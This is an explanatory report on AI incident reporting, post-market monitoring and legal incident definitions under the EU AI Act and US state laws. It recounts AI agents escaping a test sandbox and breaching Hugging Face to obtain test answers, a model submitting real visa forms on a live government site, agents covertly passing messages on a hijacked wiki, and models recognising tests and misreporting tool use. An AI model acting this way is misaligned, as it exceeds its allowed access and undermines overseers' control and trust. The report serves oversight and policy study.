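# Incident reporting, post-market monitoring and real-time mitigation for AI systems

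## Why AI systems are watched and reported on after release

Post-market monitoring of an AI system is the planned collection and review of evidence on how the system performs once people are using it. Incident reporting means telling an outside body, usually a public authority, when the system has caused harm or, under some schemes, come close to causing it. Real-time mitigation stops or limits harm while the system is running, for instance by blocking an answer or suspending the system. Companies do some of this voluntarily. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 have also begun to require it, though each law defines an incident differently.

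In an invented example, a company builds a tool that ranks emergency calls by urgency so that dispatchers can see whom to help first. The company is the provider because it developed the tool and sells it under its own name. Several dispatch centres use the tool, which makes them deployers. The affected people are the callers and the patients they call about, most of whom will never learn that software influenced how long they waited. The authority is a public body that can demand explanations and, depending on the law, order the company to correct the tool or take it off the market.

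The provider has the software and its test results. The dispatch centre knows that an ambulance came late, the family knows what the delay did, and the authority knows nothing until somebody tells it. In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) further distinguish the companies that host a model from those that build applications on it, and find that even these companies have only partial information about what happens after release. Governments are worse placed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, policymakers have limited access to information on how developers and deployers test and monitor their systems.

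### What testing before release misses

Even if the tool does well on thousands of recorded calls before the provider sells it, it should still be monitored after release, partly because a dispatch room is less orderly than a test. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, point out that most tests before release take place in controlled conditions, which leave out the variety of real use. They add that AI systems, especially generative ones, can respond differently to the same input on different occasions, so a system that handles a recorded call well once may not do so the next time.

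People also use systems in ways that nobody tested. A centre short of staff at night might let the ranking decide which callers hear a recorded message, although the provider never designed it for that. This problem is much larger for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, because one customer may use a model to summarise emails while another uses the same model to screen job applicants. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, add that some abilities of large language models may be discovered only after release and lead to kinds of incident that no one had planned for.

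The software's rankings can get worse after the test even if the software itself doesn't change. A new phone network may clip the sound of calls, or a heatwave may bring complaints that were rare in the recordings. Engineers call this drift, a change in performance caused by changes in a system's inputs, users or surroundings.

Providers also change their products after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how often successive ChatGPT models misbehaved in real conversations (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). For the median category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during the life of one release than between one release and the next. They caution that OpenAI was adjusting the models' standing instructions and other settings during those periods, which complicates the comparison. But such adjustments are also a reason to monitor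 a product after release, since the version people are using may differ from the one that passed the tests.

AI systems can also behave unexpectedly when used with other systems. Stein and Dunlop note that an AI system may perform differently once someone connects it to a web browser or a calculator, and that testers cannot foresee what will happen when two AI systems interact. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts that the AI company Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August 2026, none of which the department processed. This happened during testing, so it is not direct evidence about released products. But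 the model went outside the test plan because a page failed to load, and released systems often encounter the same problem.

Some models can also tell a test from real use, which makes a good test result harder to trust. Williams and colleagues asked a detector, itself a language model, to identify which transcripts came from tests. It caught at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests and wrongly flagged about 5% of real conversations. This shows only that tests are recognisable. A more worrying finding is that the model under study reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% and 76% of samples from two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

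### The arithmetic of rare failures

Even if real calls were exactly like the test calls and nothing ever changed, the size of the test would still be a problem. If the provider runs the tool on 3,000 independent calls and finds no harmful ranking, the true rate of harm could still be above zero.

If the rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, statisticians find the value of *p* at which such a run has a 5% chance of happening, and treat any higher rate as implausible. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This value is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the rate, and the approximation is called the rule of three. For 3,000 calls without an event, it is 1 in 1,000.

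If the dispatch centres together take 20,000 calls a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means 20 harmful rankings a day. For a system used a million times a day, the same rate means 1,000 harms a day, even if testing found none. To lower the upper limit to one harm a day at that volume, the provider would need three million tests with no harmful results.

Doctors have used this calculation for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a paper on surgical complications, points out that a complication absent from a series of operations can still happen, and that the upper limit is the worst case compatible with the data. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulatory guidance on drug safety favours the same rule for side effects that never appeared in the trials, even though it can overstate their true frequency. The 1,000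 harms a day are therefore an upper limit; the real number may be zero, and 3,000 clean tests cannot distinguish between the two.

The rule also gives a best-case result, because it assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that somebody recognises a harm when they see one. Three thousand calls from one city in one winter provide much weaker evidence than 3,000 independent calls that resemble real use.

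The gap is even wider for the largest systems. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) compare test sets of hundreds or thousands of queries with the billions that publicly used language models process every day. Each query *i* has some probability *p*ᵢ, usually tiny, of producing a given bad behaviour. The chance that at least one of *n* queries produces it is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), which approaches 1 as the number of queries grows.

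Developers are learning to test models better before release. Jones and colleagues run the same query many times to estimate its probability of producing an unwanted response, then extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small set to a much larger one. When they used 900 queries to forecast misuse risk across 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. Williams and colleagues take real conversations with an older model and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Where the rate of a misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, their method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for a conventional test set on the same categories.

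This narrows the gap but does not close it. The largest forecasting error in the OpenAI study was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues also accept that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not turn up in a simulation of one million. By the arithmetic above, the chance of seeing it is roughly one in ten. Their method also relies on records of the previous release in use, so without monitoring of that release there would be much less material for testing the next one.

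### From monitoring to correction

The work after release has six steps. Monitoring means routinely gathering evidence, whether or not anything is wrong, as when the provider compares each week's rankings with what the ambulance crews found. Detection occurs when a person or an automatic alarm finds a sign of trouble in that evidence, such as callers with slurred speech moving down the list. Mitigation limits the harm immediately, before anyone knows the cause. For example, the centres might switch off the ranking and take calls in order of arrival. Reporting gives the facts to people who would otherwise not have them, within deadlines that vary from law to law. Investigation looks for the cause, which may lie in an update, in the phone line or in the way dispatchers read the screen. Correction removes that cause permanently, by repairing the tool or withdrawing it.

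During an incident, the steps can overlap. An automatic filter may block an output before anyone has noticed a problem, and a first report may be due before the cause is confirmed. The handoffs between steps are also weak points. Participants in the workshops behind the NIST report complained that it was often unclear what to monitor and what the plan was once an anomaly had been found.

### Where the model comes from

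Monitoring and reporting after release began in other industries. Drug regulators have long collected reports after approval because, by the rule of three, a trial with a few thousand patients can miss a rare side effect. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, describes several such schemes, including the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which two US health agencies run together. Medical devices are more like the emergency-call tool than drugs are, since many contain software and fail while a hospital, rather than the manufacturer, is using them. The EU's law on medical devices used the terms "serious incident" and "corrective action" before the AI Act did.

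Aviation contributed the idea of having a body other than the regulator collect some reports. In the United States, the space agency NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Aviation also shows the value of collecting reports from many sources. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, which estimated that 91% were reported to the FAA's systems. Most reports came through one central channel, but at least ten other channels contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added detail to another 7% that had also come from other sources. A dispatcher or a patient's family could similarly add to the information in an AI provider's own logs.

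It is less clear how encouraging the record in older fields should be for AI. Stein and Dunlop credit transport safety boards with sharp falls in deaths, but only in high-income countries, and they report that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it is paired with standard corrective actions. Reporting may do little where nobody has the means to act on the reports. AI also differs from medicines because a drug keeps the formula that was tested in its trial, while software may change after testing.

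### What reports are for

Reports are meant to give early warning, let others learn from a failure, and help hold someone accountable for it. On early warning, Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) points to social media, where platforms were not required to monitor or report harms systematically, and policymakers were largely unaware of them until crises forced a reaction. Bommasani and colleagues see an advantage in defining a reportable event by its result, such as an injury or a financial loss, because the regulator then does not have to anticipate every possible cause. Learning from failures requires enough detail, from enough reporters, to show, for example, that two rival call-ranking tools share the same weakness. Holding someone accountable requires knowing who was responsible and having a body with the power to ask questions and impose consequences.

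Learning and accountability can conflict. An engineer at the provider might notice that last week's update pushed some chest-pain calls down the list, though dispatchers caught every one. Others would learn most if she wrote down exactly what went wrong, including her own part in it, but she is less likely to do so if the reader can fine her employer. Wei and Heim studied nine US industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and concluded that systems that serve both goals are rare because the two tend to require opposite designs. They suggest that a country wanting both may have to build separate systems, such as a voluntary channel for sharing safety information and another through which citizens' complaints can trigger an audit.

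Making reports compulsory does not remove the difficulty. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that compliance is low even where reporting vaccine reactions is mandatory. They suggest pairing reporting duties with safe harbours, which are legal limits on how an authority may use a candid report against whoever made it. Recent AI incidents also suggest that reporting requirements are not enough. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* discusses a run of incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into other companies' computers. Several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements, yet the public heard of these incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, the breached companies and government evaluators. Some authorities may have known more than the public, since OpenAI notified the EU when its agents breached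 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But other developers cannot learn from a report that stays with one authority.

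## What counts as an AI incident

The organisations that track AI incidents have not agreed on what one is. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that in 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definitions many governments use, still called "AI incident" an "emerging term". Reporting duties depend on the legal definition, so a provider need not tell an authority about an event that falls outside it, even if the event alarms the provider's own engineers.

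### From hazard to serious incident

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (September 2025), which explains the EU's reporting rules, quotes the OECD's definitions. An AI incident is "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm. The harm may be an injury to people's health, a disruption of critical infrastructure such as a power grid, a violation of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. A serious AI incident involves more severe harm of the same kinds, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. When the development or use of a system is only potentially harmful, the OECD calls it an "AI hazard".

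Suppose an update to the emergency-call tool makes it give too little weight to slurred speech, a common sign of a stroke. The fault is a hazard as soon as the dispatch centres install the update, even if no stroke patient has called yet. If a stroke patient calls and the tool puts her near the bottom of the list, but a dispatcher notices the slurring and sends an ambulance anyway, it is a near miss. If the dispatcher doesn't notice, and she waits an extra twenty minutes but recovers fully, it is an incident. If she dies or loses the use of an arm, it is a serious incident. The software makes the same mistake in all three calls, and the category depends on whether the dispatcher catches it and how badly the patient is harmed.

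The OECD's definition of a hazard covers near misses, but it keeps them separate from incidents. Other definitions count near misses as incidents. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, accepts any alleged "harm or near harm event", and Wei and Heim define incidents as events that "did or could have caused harm". The case of the stroke patient whom the dispatcher rescued would therefore count as an AI incident under these broader definitions but not under the OECD's.

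It is also unclear how to count repeated failures. If the faulty update delays forty callers in a week, a regulator could record one incident or forty. The OECD's phrase "series of events" allows for one, and Sidhu and colleagues list the question as an open problem in the field. The count matters most for laws with a numerical threshold, because harm to sixty people may pass a limit of fifty only if it is counted as one incident.

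### The EU's "serious incident"

The EU AI Act requires reports only of serious incidents, and it does not define ordinary ones. Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction counts as serious if it brings about at least one of four results, even indirectly. The Commission's draft guidance explains the definition for high-risk AI systems, such as tools that rank emergency calls or select job applicants.

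In the Commission's reading, a malfunction is a failure to work as intended or to reach the performance that the provider stated in its technical documentation, and an incident is an unplanned deviation in how the system performs. The Commission advises against a strict line between the two. Its examples of both are misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. If the documentation for a tool that ranks emergency calls states that it puts 95% of life-threatening calls in its top category, and drift has lowered the figure to 85%, the tool is malfunctioning even though no single ranking looks odd.

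The malfunction must also have caused the harm, or be likely to have caused it. The Commission's test is whether the harm would have happened in the same form without the malfunction. A caller's death does not count if the caller would have died at the same moment even with an ambulance already there. But the software need not cause the harm alone. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. A dispatcher who sends the ambulance elsewhere because the software ranked a call low is in much the same position as that doctor.

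Mistakes by users are harder to classify. The Commission would exclude harm that comes from wrong and unexpected use, or from unexpected errors by the people operating the system, but include harm from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. A provider could foresee that a short-staffed centre might let the ranking decide which callers hear a recorded message, so harm from that misuse would probably count. It is less clear whether harm would count if a dispatcher misread the screen. The EU's law on medical devices expressly counts errors that stem from a device's ergonomic features as incidents, but the draft guidance on AI has no such clause. A provider could argue that a confusing display led to user error and not to a malfunction. That would be unfortunate, because other dispatch centres are probably using the same display.

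Death or serious harm to health is the easiest of the four results to apply, and it is broader than it sounds. Serious harm includes a hospital stay, a longer stay than the patient would otherwise have had, or a temporary impairment of a bodily function. A caller who survives the delay but spends two more nights on a ward has suffered serious harm in this sense.

Disruption of critical infrastructure is a much narrower category, because the disruption must be irreversible as well as serious. The Commission has in mind cases such as patient records that nobody can reconstruct, or a power substation that takes years to replace. If the call-ranking tool crashed across a city for an hour, lives might be at risk, but the disruption would not be irreversible because the centres could go back to taking calls in order of arrival. A death during the crash would still be reportable under the separate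 category for deaths.

The third result is an infringement of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights. The Act does not say that the infringement must be serious, but under the Commission's reading, a provider would have to report only infringements that interfere significantly, and on a large scale, with rights under the EU's Charter. The Commission's examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, and a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. The Commission argues that authorities would otherwise receive a flow of reports that call for no action. The text does not obviously support this reading, though it may be sensible administration. A woman rejected by a hiring tool because of her gender has suffered an infringement even if she is the only one, and a court could side with her against the guidance.

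Damage to property or the environment must be serious too. For property, the Commission considers whether the item can still serve its purpose, and suggests that the damage should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. It also considers factors such as the effect on people's livelihoods. For the environment, it draws on EU environmental law and considers how far the damage extends, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. These criteria suit physical damage, such as a burnt warehouse, better than a compromised server, which engineers may be able to wipe and restore within days.

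The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that many of the definition's terms are undefined or vague. The draft clarifies some of them, though "on a large scale" is hardly more exact than "serious". The draft also leaves out general-purpose models with systemic risk, whose providers report serious incidents to the AI Office under a separate article of the Act.

### The US states' "critical safety incident"

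California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and requires them to report a "critical safety incident". The statute's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four events that qualify:

- Someone without authorisation gets into a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), changes them or copies them out, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
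- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury".
- A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. This counts only if the model was not in a test meant to provoke such deception, and if the episode shows that catastrophic risk has risen materially.

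Catastrophic risk is defined separately as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

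The list mixes low and high thresholds. One injury is enough if it results from stolen weights or a loss of control. Only the deception clause can apply before anyone has been harmed, and a developer must find that all of its conditions are met.

Ordinary product failures mostly fall outside this definition. The company that makes the emergency-call tool has probably not trained a frontier model. Even if it built the tool on another company's model, a bad ranking is not a theft of weights or, in any usual sense, a loss of control.

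New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same four-part definition. An earlier version of the New York law set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, but Sidhu and colleagues report that the final version adopted California's wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a template, to which Illinois has added yearly independent audits.

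States differ on how sure a developer must be that an incident has occurred before it has to report. In California, the reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, it runs from when the developer learns enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes a similar standard there. Illinois and New York also allow only 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California. If an engineer finds logs that suggest deception but do not prove it, the company might already have to report in New York or Illinois, even though it has arguably not yet discovered an incident under California's wording.

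### When the AI system is the source of the trouble

In October 2026 the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It defines a control incident by what an AI agent does rather than by the harm that follows. (The guidance refers to "super intelligence" agents, using the US administration's current term for advanced AI.) A control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits their operator has set, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or maintain human oversight. Such actions count whether they happen in development, evaluation or ordinary use, even if nobody outside the company notices.

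A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. For example, an agent might try to send data to an outside server and fail only because the network happened to be down. The agencies define near misses because such events may reveal gaps in the operator's controls.

The word "uninstructed" excludes prompt injection, in which an attacker plants a command in material that an agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent obeys it. The agent has acted against its operator's wishes, but it has also followed an instruction, and the agencies treat its action as instructed. They do the same where someone has deliberately built a hidden trigger into the model. To explain the distinction, they compare control incidents with cybersecurity incidents. A computer system or its information is the target of a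 cybersecurity incident, while the AI system is the source of a control incident.

This distinction is useful because the remedies differ. After a prompt injection, the operator needs to find out how the attacker's text reached the agent, while after a control incident the operator needs to find out why the agent acted as it did. For example, the dispatch centres might add an agent that is allowed to suggest moving an ambulance but must leave the decision to a person. If the agent reassigns an ambulance on its own initiative, that is a control incident, but if it does so because a malicious caller dictated a command to it, that is a prompt injection rather than a control incident. If the patient who was waiting for that ambulance dies, the EU's definition could well cover both cases.

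One event can also be both kinds of incident, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without being told to. Some control incidents have nothing to do with computer security, such as the unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and movements of physical machinery that the agencies mention. Elsewhere NIST uses the broader sense. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) groups attacks on AI systems together with harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

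The definition's weak point is the word "significant". The agencies ask companies to set their own criteria and severity scores, and leave a common scale to future work. Two developers could therefore classify the same behaviour differently.

### Four cases

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to particular events. Two of the four cases below are hypothetical. In one, the emergency-call tool gives a dying caller a low rank. In the other, a hiring tool discriminates against women in a way that only statistics can show. The remaining two cases happened in 2026.

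On July 16 Hugging Face disclosed a serious breach of its systems and said an autonomous AI agent had carried it out from start to finish. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI was testing the offensive cyber skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased one. It had turned off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to obtain the answers to the test. Nobody seems to have instructed them to do this. OpenAI said it learned of the problem only after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026).

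In the other real case, Anthropic's model filed 20 visa applications on a live government website during a test. Hoefer reports that Anthropic itself informed the government and that the State Department says its systems were never compromised.

| Case | OECD | EU serious incident | State critical safety incident | Control incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency-call tool ranks a dying caller low | Serious incident, if the delay contributed to the death | Yes, on the same condition | No | No: the tool did its assigned task badly |
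| Hiring tool discriminates, visibly only in aggregate | Incident, probably serious | Yes, if on a large scale | No | No |
| OpenAI models breach Hugging Face | Probably an incident | Disputed | Probably not | Yes |
| Anthropic model files 20 visa applications | Hazard, unless the wasted effort counts as harm | No: none of the four results | No | Yes, on Hoefer's reading |

The hiring tool shows that some harms are hard to describe as events. Suppose the tool shortlists 40% of men and 28% of equally qualified women. An employer with ten applicants of each sex would expect to see four men and about three women on the shortlist, and would suspect nothing. Across 1,000 women, the tool has removed about 120 who would have been shortlisted at the men's rate, but nobody can identify them. So the Commission's causal test, whether the harm would have occurred without the fault, has a clear result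 for the group but not for any single applicant. The incident also has no clear date, except perhaps the day someone calculated the disparity. Each employer has too few applicants to calculate it reliably, but the provider could do so with data from all its customers.

The laws that define incidents by harm cover tools that do their assigned jobs badly, while the control-incident definition covers agents that act outside their assigned jobs. Neither approach covers all four cases in the table. That doesn't justify merging them, because a discriminatory hiring tool and a runaway agent need different investigators. But a government that adopts only one will miss a large class of incidents.

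### Did anyone have to report the Hugging Face breach?

Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably doesn't count as an incident under the state laws. They find that three of the four events in the shared definition require actual harm of a kind that did not occur, which leaves the deception clause. The models may have deceived OpenAI, since they went around its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. Or they may have just used every available means, and the facts public in July did not reveal whether they tried to hide their actions. The exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed this one to measure cyber skills in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet is a materially increased catastrophic risk, because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far short of fifty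 casualties or a billion dollars.

According to GovAI, California officials also concluded that the breach did not meet the state's mandatory threshold. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that no AI breakout so far has clearly met that threshold.

Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that the definition makes reporting depend on the findings of an investigation, when a report is meant to give authorities the facts they need to start one. Someone has to investigate to know whether a model deceived its developer or whether an event reveals greater catastrophic risk. The "reasonable belief" standard in New York and Illinois eases this problem a little, but developers there still need some grounds for thinking that every condition holds, and they decide how thoroughly to investigate.

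The EU case is more contested. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) argue that the breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta cite the same article for nearly the opposite point, that the definition of a serious incident arguably would not cover the breach because it caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. They add that the Commission's guidance does count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but is not binding.

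One way to reconcile the two positions is to separate the Act's text from the guidance and code of practice that accompany it. If the duty to report depends strictly on the four results, Fischer and Presta have the stronger case, because only harm to property comes close, and the Commission's tests for that harm concern property that loses its use. If the Commission's guidance is a fair reading of the Act, a breach of this size is reportable. OpenAI had also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which sets a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI notified the AI Office, but this doesn't settle the legal question, since a company under that much scrutiny might well file a report that the law doesn't require.

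A second dispute is whether the Act applied to these models at all. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the breach therefore likely falls outside the reporting rules. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that, according to OpenAI, the model chiefly responsible was internal and never released. But Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies cannot assume that models they keep in-house are out of scope.

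The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might amount to placing it on the market, but that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was not enough for legal certainty. His objection is reasonable, because a developer has to know before an incident whether it must report one. The Commission's best argument may be that the exemption does not cover real-world testing, and the incident involved Hugging Face's actual servers. But OpenAI had planned a sandbox test, and neither the Commission nor a court has settled whether a test can become a real-world one by accident.

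### Near misses and internal testing

GovAI proposes that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. This would make much of the argument over what counts as an incident unnecessary.

One reason to count near misses is that they give a provider more events to study. If dispatchers catch 19 of every 20 dangerously low rankings, a provider that counts only harmed callers has one event instead of twenty. One case of slurred speech might be chance, but fourteen out of twenty would point to a fault in the software. Since the cause is the same whether or not the dispatcher steps in, the nineteen near misses are almost as informative as the one that harmed a caller. Sidhu and colleagues observe that other high-risk industries routinely collect near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Arnold and Llerena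 add that under a law triggered only by mass casualties, a government would learn little beyond what was in the news.

The objection is that there would be too many reports. At the upper limit in the earlier example, 20 dangerous rankings a day out of 20,000 calls, there would be 7,300 a year, of which dispatchers would catch about 6,900. If an official spent half an hour on each near miss, this one product would occupy two people full time. The problem is worse for chatbots, because it isn't clear how close to harm an event must come to count as a near miss. Every harmful answer that a filter blocks could count, and a provider with a good filter would then file more reports than a provider with none. The Commission's worry about reports that call for no action is reasonable here.

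But this objection applies to individual reports, and the law can require other kinds. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies aggregate and anonymise reports, and file many of them periodically instead of urgently. The call-ranking provider could send a quarterly table of near misses by type, with a full account only when a new type appears. They also point out that existing state laws require little more than a date and a short description, so a wider definition would add little work for developers. It would add more for the authority, which has to read the reports. Arnold and Llerena concede that reporting to an agency without the power or expertise to act brings most of the burden of reporting and little of the benefit.

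The worry about numbers applies much less to control incidents at frontier developers, because there are few such companies and an agent that gets into somebody else's computers is still a notable event. The harm so far has also been a poor guide to which incidents deserve attention. TNW reports that OpenAI agents took over a disused German wiki for two months and made about 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and nobody has demonstrated any measurable harm from it. OpenAI reported it to the Commission, but TNW notes that no obvious deadline applies when a model misbehaves without concrete consequences. Few people would want a regulator to wait until such agents had done damage.

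Internal testing needs more careful treatment. Arnold and Llerena give good reasons to include it, since developers use their most capable models in-house first, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public versions. But many tests are designed to provoke bad behaviour, and a developer whose test catches a model trying to escape is doing what it should. If every such result were a reportable incident, the companies with the most thorough tests would have the worst records and might respond by testing less. Arnold and Llerena see a similar danger in duties that apply only once a company has carried out a risk assessment, and they propose minimum requirements for the assessments so that no company gains by skipping them.

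A workable rule might require developers to report promptly whenever an agent under test reaches people or systems outside the test, whether or not it does any harm. This would cover the Hugging Face and visa application incidents, and the wiki incident if the agents involved were under test. It would miss an agent that switches off its own monitoring inside the laboratory. The federal agencies would count that as a control incident, and it may be the most important warning. Periodic summaries may be enough for such events, and California already has a channel for them. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, though these summaries don't currently have to list near misses.

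## How post-market monitoring works

A provider can report an incident only if it knows about it. If an emergency-call tool keeps ranking stroke patients too low and dispatchers at one centre keep correcting it, the provider may never find out. The EU AI Act therefore requires providers of high-risk systems to look for evidence of such errors even if no one has complained.

### What Article 72 requires

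Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to set up and document a monitoring system that will "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on how the AI system performs throughout its lifetime. The data must allow the provider to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The effort should be proportionate to the technology and its risks, so a tool that affects how fast ambulances arrive should need more monitoring than one that marks school tests.

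Article 72 does not require real-time monitoring or set an interval between reviews. Under the Act's definition of a post-market monitoring system, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, the provider reviews experience with the system to identify any need to "immediately apply" corrective or preventive action, so the speed requirement concerns the action rather than the review. Engineers have no settled answer on how often to monitor either. A participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" at one of the workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on for NIST's report.

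The emergency-call tool should record every call as it happens, because nobody can reconstruct a missing record later. Comparing its rankings with hospital diagnoses can wait for a weekly review, since the diagnoses take days to arrive.

The monitoring system must follow a written plan, which forms part of the product's technical documentation. The original Act told the Commission to adopt a binding template for this plan, with a list of its elements, by 2 February 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that instruction with one to publish guidance, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. According to its recitals, a binding template was not strictly necessary, and the change would give providers flexibility to fit monitoring to their own organisations. But authorities may now find it harder to compare providers' plans. The guidance could also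 arrive only three months before the main duties for tools like this one apply in December 2027, and providers will have had to build most of their logging by then.

A provider writing a plan today has to decide for itself what to measure, what level is normal and how large a change should prompt action. Participants in the NIST workshops named missing baselines and thresholds as a gap. Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, partly fills it by requiring providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds they defined in advance. If the emergency-call tool had to put 90% of life-threatening calls in its top category to pass testing, 90% is the obvious baseline for monitoring.

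### How evidence reaches the provider

Most of the evidence comes from logs. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, so that providers and deployers can spot risks and monitor how the system is working. The article lists what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database, and that list includes the people who verified each match. The provider of the emergency-call tool would want to log at least the time, the software version, the ranking and what the dispatcher then did.

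*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs typically cover system events such as inputs, outputs and errors, but many serious failures arise from the way people and AI systems share the work. For example, a log that recorded only how the system ranked calls would not show that dispatchers at one centre had stopped checking the calls at the bottom of the list.

Providers must keep these logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Article 26 sets the same duty and limit for deployers. If the tool runs on a dispatch centre's own servers, the centre may have all the logs and the provider none.

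Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions for use and, where relevant, to inform the provider. The provider therefore has considerable influence over what its customers look for. If it asks centres to note every low-ranked call that a dispatcher moved up, it will regularly receive reports of near misses, but if it asks only for "appropriate monitoring", it will probably receive very little. When a centre identifies a serious incident, it must tell the provider immediately and then the authorities.

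It is less clear whether a provider can require a centre to share its data. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and neither article plainly gives the provider a right to recordings of calls or data on patient outcomes. A careful provider would settle this in the sales contract. The Act also exempts sensitive operational data held by law-enforcement authorities, which could matter where the police run the dispatch centre. It defines such data narrowly, as data on criminal offences whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings, so the exemption might cover a recording of a shooting but not an ordinary call about chest pain.

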